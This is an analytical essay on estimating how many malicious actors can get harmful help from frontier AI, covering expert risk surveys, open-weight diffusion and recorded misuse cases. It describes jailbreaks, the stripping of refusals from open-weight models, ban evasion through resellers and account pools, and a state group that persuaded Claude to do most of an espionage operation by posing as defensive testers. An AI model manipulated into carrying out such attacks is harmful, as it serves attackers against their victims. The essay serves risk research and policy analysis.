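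Agents also leave parts of an attack to people. A ransomware gang has to choose victims who will pay, negotiate with them, move the money and avoid arrest. The simulated networks in which agents have done well mostly lacked defenders who could respond to an alarm. A beginner with a strong agent may therefore be able to break into a neglected system but fail to profit from it. Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to negotiate or move money, so agents could help vandals and hostile states sooner than they help thieves.

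In biology, agents could do the planning and computer work, but somebody still has to do the experiments. Some laboratories let customers run experiments through robots, which reduces the need for laboratory skill, but Transformer reports that the work is still too complex to automate fully. In the same article, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects agents to start operating specialised biological design software for people who couldn't use it themselves. That would help with choosing the right DNA sequences, which was one of the things the trial's novices struggled with. It would help much less with keeping cells alive for several weeks, although more than half of the novices without AI managed that.

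## How experts estimate access

No one seems to have measured what share of any group of malicious actors can get harmful help from a frontier model. Researchers who need to estimate the resulting risk ask specialists and trained forecasters instead. They usually ask about the risk as a whole, or about an attacker who already has the model, so the answers don't include a separate estimate of the share with access.

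### The question that surveys leave out

No published survey seems to include a direct question about what share of a stated group could use a stated capability, although a little-known one may exist. A round percentage on a machine-written website, with no stated population, capability, date or basis, isn't evidence.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, came close to asking. They studied a criminal group that breaks into a large American company and tries to install malicious software. The group's chance of succeeding at that step with an AI model's help depends on two probabilities:

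$$P(\text{access})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{success}\mid\text{access})$$

The researchers told their experts to assume that the group had access, either through a jailbreak or by having the weights, and to estimate only the second probability. Without AI, the group would succeed 25% of the time. The experts estimated that this would rise to 30–35% with the models available at the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

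The probability of access, which the study left out, could matter as much as the one they estimated. If a strong model raises a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, the average across all such groups is 30% when a fifth of them have access and 45% when four-fifths do. Leaving it out was reasonable in this study because a hacking benchmark provides no evidence about who can get past a model's filters.

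Interviews with people who have used AI for violence provide a different kind of evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes conversations with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, try new tactics and make its weapons more effective. At least one terrorist organisation therefore had some access, but interviews with 27 people who left one group can't show what share of terrorists have it. Some of the requests looked harmless on their own, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, so the group may have got a lot of help without a jailbreak.

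A direct question would have to be much more specific. For example, researchers could ask what percentage of individual professional hackers who want to build a worm could get useful help from a particular closed model with three months and $10,000. They could check part of the answer by giving a random sample of security professionals the same model, time and money.

### A bioterrorism model with access set to one

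*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimated the chance that a lone attacker or a very small group would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its model has six parameters: the number of people with a given education, the fraction who could make a virus in a laboratory, the fraction whom the authorities or other defences would stop, the fraction who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

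| Group | Size | Could make a virus, without and with the AI | Would try in a year, without and with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 per million, no change |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 per million |

In this model, the AI increases the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters, people with top scores in past forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work. Their median estimates were 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. The risk in the model rises only about sevenfold, while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable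 people come from groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to attempt an attack.

In this scenario, a controlled trial must find that the AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts must judge that its attack plans are good enough. Righetti applies the gain to everyone in each group and assumes no further mitigations, which amounts to setting the access share to one. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found nothing close to a ten-point gain among novices.

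If only a fraction *a* of these people could get the AI's help, the yearly risk would be roughly

$$0.15\% + 0.85\%\times a$$

This gives a risk of 0.24% if a tenth have access and 0.58% if half do. The actual risk could be higher for the same share with access, since skilled actors tend to have more access.

### The worm survey

Halstead and Righetti asked how the risk would change if a developer released the same model in different ways. In the first round, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded. A second round the following winter had 13 superforecasters and only four experts, and did not repeat the questions about release.

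The questions used the scenario described earlier, in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write attack code like the NSA's. Halstead and Righetti call such code "elite exploits" and require it to work on more than ten million machines. Respondents then considered three release policies.

| Policy | What attackers can get | What defenders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights, with no refusals | The same |
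| Closed, with safeguards | A service with refusals and protection against jailbreaks | The same restricted service |
| Defenders first | The restricted service for four months, then the weights | An unrestricted version from the start, for seven organisations, including Microsoft and Google |

The median expert estimated a 41% chance that, with open release, at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026, 3.5 times the expert baseline. The median superforecaster estimated 15%, three times the baseline. These ratios imply baselines of about 12% and 5% a year. Halstead and Righetti attribute damage on that scale to only one worm since 2009, NotPetya, which is a rate of one in 17 years, or about 6% a year.

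Both medians were lower if the developer kept the model closed, with most of the effect on less skilled actors. Some respondents expected monitoring to reveal suspicious patterns but not to distinguish attackers from legitimate security researchers. Many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights and sell elite exploits as a service, letting unskilled actors benefit from a model they could not access themselves.

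The survey's assumptions partly explain the worry about theft. Under the closed policy, the developer has security at RAND's second level, which should stop a lone hacker but not a well-funded gang or a state. Respondents' estimates of how much this policy reduces risk therefore already account for theft as well as jailbreaks.

### The biorisk survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the worm survey, had already carried out a larger one on biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasters' answers were similar.

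The institute's summaries do not specify a release policy for the 1.5% figure. Respondents may have pictured whatever mix of open and closed models they expected by 2028, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the risk under open release.

The questions about mitigation used a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two measures in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the first measure as a requirement that frontier models be closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks. The second is a legal requirement in the major economies that companies making custom genetic material screen their customers and orders. The institute charts the effect of each measure separately, but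 its summaries give a figure only for the two together.

### Deriving a share from changes in risk

These surveys contain indirect information about access. Let *B* be the yearly risk without the new AI capability, $R_0$ the risk if the developer releases the model openly, and $R_1$ the risk if the model stays behind safeguards. Suppose there are *N* malicious actors, and each adds the same amount *h* to the yearly risk if they can get the model's help. If open release gives all of them that help and safeguards leave a fraction *a* with it, then

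$$R_0=B+Nh,\qquad R_1=B+aNh$$

and therefore

$$a=\frac{R_1-B}{R_0-B}$$

This implied share is the part of the added risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It is an inference from the two surveys' figures. Neither survey team calculated it, and the respondents might not accept it.

If some actors lack the hardware or skill to use even an open-weight model, the ratio is the share of actors with access divided by the share who could use an open version. If only 60% could use the open version, a ratio of 50% would mean that 30% of all actors have access.

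For worms, the expert figures are about 11.7% for *B* and 41% for $R_0$. Halstead and Righetti show the risk under safeguards in a chart without stating the medians, but the implications of different answers are easy to calculate.

| Risk with safeguards, compared with open release | Implied share, experts | Implied share, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 86% | 85% |
| 25% lower | 65% | 63% |
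| 50% lower | 30% | 25% |

If safeguards halve the total risk, this implies a share well below half, because safeguards on a new model cannot remove the risk that existed before it. The chance of at least one attack also rises more slowly than the number of attackers, and correcting for this lowers the experts' 30% to 26%.

For biology, the published figures give

$$a=\frac{0.4-0.3}{1.25-0.3}\approx 11\%$$

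The experts' answers are weak evidence that safeguards would keep about nine in ten would-be bioterrorists from getting AI's help, because that figure depends on a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point. If the institute rounded 0.3% and 0.4% to the nearest tenth, the share who would still get help could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

### What else could explain the biology figure

Screening orders for genetic material is a bigger problem for this calculation than rounding. It stops attackers from getting materials, whether or not they have an AI model, so it reduces the baseline risk as well as the added risk. If screening lets a fraction *k* of attacks through, then

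$$R_1=k\,\big[B+a(R_0-B)\big]$$

The implied share now depends on how effective the experts thought screening would be.

| Attacks that screening lets through | Implied share with access |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 32% | 100% |

In the last row, screening accounts for the entire fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, and the AI safeguards have no effect. The combined figure is therefore compatible with any share from 11% to 100%. Separate figures for the two measures would narrow this range a lot.

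### Testing the other assumptions

The derivation also assumes that each actor adds the same amount of risk. The worm respondents did not believe this, since they expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled actors. When actors differ in risk, the formula gives the share with access weighted by damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actors are skilled, and each would add 20 times as much risk as an unskilled actor. If safeguards stop all of the unskilled actors and none of the skilled ones, 5% of the actors still have access, but the formula gives 51%.

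To convert this figure to a share of people, an analyst would need to know how much risk each class contributes. Halstead and Righetti, their experts and their superforecasters disagreed substantially about that.

Safeguards may also affect the risk without changing who has access. A closed model with refusals is less useful to defenders, who then repair fewer flaws. That raises the risk under safeguards and makes the implied share too high. A respondent who thought open release would help defenders more than attackers would estimate a higher risk under the closed policy, and the formula could then produce a share above 100%. Monitoring makes the implied share too low if it deters actors who could get the model's help.

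The defenders-first policy has to be interpreted differently. If the model appears at the start of the year and the safeguards work perfectly for four months, attackers have access for eight months out of twelve, an average share of 67%. If respondents' answers implied a lower share, they must have expected defenders to make good use of the head start.

Both surveys also describe a world unlike the present one, in which frontier models in general are closed. The worm survey's closed policy assumes this, and the biorisk survey's first measure would require it. Respondents were therefore judging safeguards in a world where attackers could not download a comparable model. Because open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, the share of actors with access to a fixed capability could be much higher than even a perfect version of this calculation would suggest.

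The last difficulty is that *B*, $R_0$ and $R_1$ are medians, and the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Here are three invented respondents, with risks in percent a year:

| | *B* | $R_1$ | $R_0$ | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Second respondent | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 41% |
| Third respondent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
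| Median of each column of risks | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 11% |

The medians match those in the biorisk survey, so their ratio is also 11%, even though all three respondents believe the share is at least 29%. Calculating each respondent's ratio first and then taking the median of those ratios would fix this. Both teams could do that with the answers they already have.

### How far to trust the answers

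The worm survey had only eight experts, and they were not a random sample. Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Even if the eight had been a random sample of their profession, a 93% confidence range for the profession's median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. With 46 experts, as in the biorisk survey, a similar range would be much narrower, running from about the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th-lowest.

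*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who revised their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasoning. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with cost-effective mitigations. These estimates combine access with motive, skill and defence, so even a panel this large doesn't show whether few actors have access or many do but most fail.

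The wording of a question can change experts' answers more than the policy does. When Halstead and Righetti asked about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, the experts' baseline answers implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year. When they asked the experts to assign probabilities to different amounts of total damage, the median was about $15 billion. The second question also covers smaller attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that this explains the gap, and they consider the higher baseline implausible. An implied share uses a baseline twice, so an error of that size could easily change the result from a low share to a high one.

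Most of the questions were also conditional on events that may never happen, so it may never be possible to score the answers. Respondents may also have treated the condition as evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if AI can enable a quarter of lone hackers to write elite exploits, it has probably made gangs and states more capable as well, as some respondents pointed out.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that analysts cannot list all the catastrophes AI might cause, and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Both surveys follow this pattern, since one covers worms like those of 2017 and the other covers an epidemic. An actor might use the same access for something neither survey covers.

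Both sets of answers are also dated, because the respondents were judging the capabilities and safeguards of systems that developers have since replaced. The worm respondents answered the release questions before Mythos Preview existed and before some jailbreaks began to take AISI's experts hours instead of minutes. The biology respondents had not yet seen OpenAI's o3.

Nobody has tested how accurately experts estimate access, but there are results for a related skill, predicting what models can do. Experts expected capabilities to arrive much later than they did. Most respondents to the biorisk survey expected AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

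Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what people could do with the models, and expected far more novices to finish the laboratory trial than actually did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. The trial forecasts are more relevant to effective access than the first set, because they concern real people using the models. The results suggest giving superforecasters at least as much weight as subject specialists, though one trial is weak evidence for preferring either.

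The same forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. Suppose a fraction *f* of the existing risk comes from people who would benefit as much as the trial's participants, and the rest would not change. Then

$$(1-f)+5f=2$$

which gives $f=0.25$. On this reading, the forecasters thought that about three-quarters of today's risk came from people or obstacles that better laboratory help would not affect. That would limit how much any safeguard on an AI model could reduce the risk, even if it denied access to every novice.

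### Predictions about the route to an attack

Experts can also predict which route the first successful attacker will take. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind them, discusses the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

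Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer can make a closed model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse by combining filtered training data, refusals, conversation monitoring and checks on users. He says that Hugging Face holds about 15,000 open-weight models that people have altered to stop refusing, and that it would cost an attacker a few thousand dollars at most to remove a model's safeguards.

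Part of this prediction would be hard to disprove, because almost any closed model that helped with an attack would look poorly safeguarded afterward. A fair test would require someone to rate the safeguards of the leading closed models before the attack, then check whether the attacker had used one with a low rating. An attack using weights stolen from a well-protected developer would be clearer evidence against the prediction.

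We would also learn little about how many actors have access from a correct prediction of which route attackers will use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 malicious actors can use a downloaded model, ten others can get past the strong protections on a closed one, and all 310 are equally likely to attack. About 97% of attacks would then involve the downloaded model. If only 30 actors could use the downloaded model and one other could get past the closed model's protections, that percentage would be the same, but the share of actors with access would be 3% instead of 31%.

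## Whether access is increasing

Nobody has measured the share of malicious actors who have access to frontier AI on two different dates, so claims that it is growing rest on an argument about how AI models spread. The argument is much stronger for a fixed capability, such as writing a working browser exploit, than for whatever the best models can do at the time.

### The argument for a fixed capability

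The argument has five premises. Downloadable models keep improving, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. Users can remove the models' safeguards. Each year, more people can run a model of a given ability. Finally, no change to closed models offsets these effects.

Let $D(t)$ be the share of actors who can use a downloaded model that meets the threshold at date *t*. Let $C(t)$ be the share who can't do that but can get the same help some other way, such as by jailbreaking a closed model. Nobody belongs to both groups, so

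$$A(t)=D(t)+C(t)$$

If the first four premises are true, *D* never falls. The fifth means that *C* never falls by more than *D* rises.

The progress from gpt-oss to Kimi K3 on simulated networks supports the first premise. But further improvement in open-weight models depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. If those companies stopped publishing, *D* would stay near zero for capabilities that no open-weight model has reached, but it would not fall for capabilities that open-weight models already have.

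A model can also improve in general without becoming more capable in a dangerous field. A developer who filtered nearly all the dangerous biology out of the training data could publish a model that was better than last year's at most things but less useful to a bioterrorist. Last year's model would still be available, though, so filtering can only delay when published models reach the next threshold of dangerous capability.

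Even companies that campaign for open weights accept that nobody can recall them once released. In the industry's July letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. However, if a capability is defined as "can break into an up-to-date company network", a released model may lose it, because defenders will eventually repair many of the flaws that today's models can find. This matters less in biology, because defenders cannot regularly patch the human body as they can software.

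The argument assumes that people will still be able to remove safeguards, but not that removing them will get easier. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version that doesn't refuse. In a week-long exercise, Mindgard also got Kimi K2.6 to produce material on terrorism, cyberattacks and bioweapons without altering its weights. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and material that reads as dangerous may still be wrong. But the result is consistent with the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, whose safeguards gave little protection. If developers learned to make weights resist alteration, this would protect only models released afterwards.

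The fourth premise holds for money, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling several-fold a year. It is less certain for skill, since free use of leading models did little to help novices in the laboratory trial. In hacking, ready-made software may supply some of the missing skill. In 2025, Anthropic first documented a method of letting an AI agent run most of an attack, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download programs that reproduce much of the method.

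The fifth premise is false until an open-weight model reaches the threshold, and mostly true afterwards. Suppose no open-weight model meets the threshold and 20% of a group can jailbreak a closed model that does. Better safeguards could then cut the share with access from 20% to 5%. If a company later publishes the weights of a model that meets the threshold, and 40% of the group can use it, the share rises to at least 40%. Even perfect safeguards on every closed model could not bring it below 40%.

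A share can therefore fall for months and then jump. The jump has probably happened for browser exploits, which GLM-5.3 can build. It may not have happened for AISI's hardened company network, which only closed models are known to have broken into. In biology, nobody has published scores that show which thresholds open-weight models have passed.

The discussion so far assumes a fixed group of malicious actors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 have access, and easier tools then attract another 1,000, of whom 200 get access. The number with access rises from 300 to 500, but the share falls from 30% to 25%, so a risk assessment that tracked only the share would show an improvement.

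### The moving frontier

Under the strict definition, an open-weight model counts only if it matches the best model in existence, so it doesn't matter whether open models trail by ten months or four. While they trail, the share of malicious actors who can use frontier AI depends on who can get access to the best closed model. That share probably fell in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Before that, anyone with an account could at least try to jailbreak the leading announced models. The share may have risen again when Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra to the public, although both models had stronger safeguards than earlier ones.

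The misuse cases Anthropic disclosed for December 2025 to August 2026 are consistent with a low strict share. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. This evidence is limited because Fable came out only in June and was offline for part of the summer, and most people could never open a Mythos account. Anthropic also could not report misuse it failed to detect.

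If the definition allows a tolerance of $\tau$ months, the trend depends on the size of $\tau$. Suppose again that a new leading open-weight model arrives every *m* months and starts $L_0$ months behind. The best download then counts as near the frontier for this fraction of the time:

$$\frac{\tau-L_0}{m}\qquad\text{for } L_0\le\tau\le L_0+m$$

With a smaller tolerance the fraction is zero, and with a larger one it is 100%.

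AISI's estimates of how far open models lag in hacking have midpoints of 8 months for the 2025 models and 5.5 months for the 2026 ones. If a new leading model arrives every two months, measured access rises from zero to 25% with a six-month tolerance, stays at zero with a three-month tolerance, and stays at 100% with a 12-month tolerance. The midpoints are crude, but the calculation shows that the same improvement in open models can look like a large gain in access or none, depending on the tolerance.

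The jump in closed models' hacking ability in spring 2026 complicates this further. In July, an open-weight model could count as near the frontier by matching the closed models of January, which predated the jump, even if it was much weaker than Mythos Preview. By late October, Mythos Preview had been out for more than six months, so an open-weight model had to match it to count. GLM-5.3 came close on browser exploits but was six to seven months behind on Epoch's broader hacking index, so it narrowly misses a six-month tolerance.

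For hacking, the strict share has probably fallen since early 2026, but the share with a tolerance of about a year has probably risen. Open-weight models fell within that tolerance throughout, and they became cheaper to run and altered copies became easier to find. For tolerances in between, the direction is unclear because safeguards on closed models have also improved, though unevenly.

### Recorded misuse

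Cases of misuse are a separate kind of evidence because they show that particular people got help from a model. Most of the well-known cases come from three companies.

| Disclosure | Actor | Model and route | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored espionage group | Claude, which the group misled about the purpose of the work | Most of the hands-on hacking |
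| Google, May 2026 | Criminal groups planning a mass attack | Unidentified, though probably not Google's Gemini | Help finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The users of 832 banned accounts | Claude, mostly through its coding tool | Mainly writing malware and hiding it |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A scam network in Cambodia | ChatGPT, through a coordinated set of accounts | Fake personas, translation and forged documents |
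| Anthropic, September 2026 | Biologists, some on state-backed programmes | Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5, through resellers and disguised accounts | Anything from clerical help to a complete grant application |

The espionage campaign is the clearest case of an AI model doing most of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates its first signs to mid-September 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity company. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People still set the strategy and directed the final removal of data (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). A state group already has skilled hackers,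 so its success is weak evidence about what a beginner could do.

The criminals in Google's case were also experienced. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if they had a valid password. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped, partly because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google warned the maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit's use. Google did not identify the model, so we can't tell which route the criminals used to access it.

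Google also found state-linked groups preparing for bans by setting up many accounts, so that a ban would remove only one of them. One group, which Google links to China, used relay software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another tried a program that automatically registers premium accounts and passes phone verification.

Guru and colleagues studied far more people, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model could contribute and the actual or potential impact. The proportion at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. An actor's technical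 skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the score, which suggests that some people with little skill were getting substantial help.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that combined romance, investment and gambling frauds, posed as police officers demanding fines, and used ChatGPT to talk to victims and make forged passports. The network may have dealt with hundreds of people. Its members mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. The case shows that organised criminals can use a closed service, but it is poor evidence about access to frontier capabilities because much weaker models could do most of this work.

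Anthropic's biological cases are the hardest to interpret, because the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but they used methods that malicious actors could also use. One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and later used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

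Filters limited what some of these people could get. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could use only two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. But Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for a reseller's customer on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons.

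The same disclosures report that criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' credentials for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The group completed some of its thefts within a few hours, so detecting the misuse weeks later would not have prevented them.

### What company records miss

In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, the British defence think tank observes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. This could mean that criminals prefer them, or only that their providers can see what users do. If $n_c$ and $n_o$ are the true numbers of cases with closed and open-weight models, and $d_c$ and $d_o$ the fractions that somebody detects, the proportion of known cases that involve closed models is

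$$\frac{n_c d_c}{n_c d_c+n_o d_o}$$

Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse with closed models and 300 with open-weight ones, and investigators detect 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. They would know of 20 closed cases and three open ones. Closed models would account for 87% of known cases but 25% of all cases.

Companies occasionally see the missing cases when an actor uses both kinds of model. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own machines with local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. Scripps News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had caught users refining a phishing system that would run on DeepSeek.

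Cases that involve more than one model are also harder to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an actor may use different models at different stages of an operation. The company that reports the case sees its own model's part most clearly, so an operation that depended mainly on an open-weight model could be recorded as misuse of a closed one.

Evidence from outside the AI companies provides a partial check. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram uses mostly closed AI. People who have seen a group at work can describe its use of both open and closed models, so the preference may be real. However, the group reportedly started using AI in 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker.

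Investigators can also start from the attack. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime describes FunkSec, a gang with apparently limited skill that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group in 2024. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. This approach can detect users of downloaded models, but investigators can rarely tell from the code which model wrote it, and a careful attacker can remove the signs that any model did.

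A rising number of known cases may reflect wider use, better detection or greater willingness to publish. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it knew of no company that had previously disclosed possible misuse of its own models for biological weapons. By that account, the public record went from no such disclosures to five cases at once, which is almost no evidence of when the activity began. OpenAI started investigating the Cambodian network only after a tip from WhatsApp.

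Better detection could also account for the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found, and they acknowledge that it may have contributed. The share of accounts in their study at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 2.5. The figures would look the same with no change in the users if Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a big improvement for one year, but not implausible for a company that was building new detection systems. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and a more ambitious attack probably leaves more detail.

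The score may also have drifted, because up to 35 of its 100 points depend on the model's capacity to enable the harm and on the type of interface. Claude improved during the year, so the same person making the same request could score higher at the end of it. In that case, users' effective access would have grown without any change in their behaviour. Guru and colleagues also have some evidence that behaviour changed, since more accounts asked for help with tasks that attackers do only after breaking into a network.

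Anthropic could distinguish between some of these explanations by counting only the later accounts that its early-2025 detection methods would have caught, and scoring them all with the same model. Even then, the trend would apply only to Claude. If stronger filters lead malicious users to switch to downloaded models, the number of known cases could fall while the number of people with access rises.

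### Whether wider access also helps defenders

Many people accept that access is growing but argue that it doesn't make the world more dangerous, because defenders get the same models. This was a central argument in the July 2026 letter, which Axios says was prompted by Kimi K3's release. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and they expect many independent teams to find and repair more flaws than a few companies could. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since intruders can breach those models and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong.

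Amodei, replying for Anthropic, disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid vaccines. He does not ask for a ban on open weights, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants developers to test powerful models rigorously before release to determine whether they help attackers or defenders more.

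Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and many of the other signatories host those models or build products on them, while Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

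In hacking, the signatories are right that defenders benefit, and Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its own servers is a good example. The difficulty is that finding a flaw is only part of the defence. Suppose users take *P* days to install a fix and attackers need *E* days to turn the published fix into a working attack. Users are then exposed for

$$\max(0,\,P-E)$$

days. If *P* is 20 days and a better model cuts *E* from 30 days to one, the exposure goes from nothing to 19 days. A defender with the same model can find flaws sooner, which helps against attackers who would have discovered them independently. But each published fix also gives attackers something to work from, and the exposure shrinks only if installation gets faster too.

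Attackers can automate their response to defenders as well. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and modified it until they no longer did. Previously, attackers had to rebuild their tools by hand once defenders recognised them. The group used Claude, so keeping frontier models closed would not by itself have prevented this.

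Part of the letter's argument supports giving defenders access, which a company can do without publishing weights, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. Such programmes work less well for small hospitals or volunteers who maintain widely used software, because they may not qualify. These defenders would gain the most from open weights if they had the staff and hardware to use them, but many don't and depend on a supplier to find and fix flaws.
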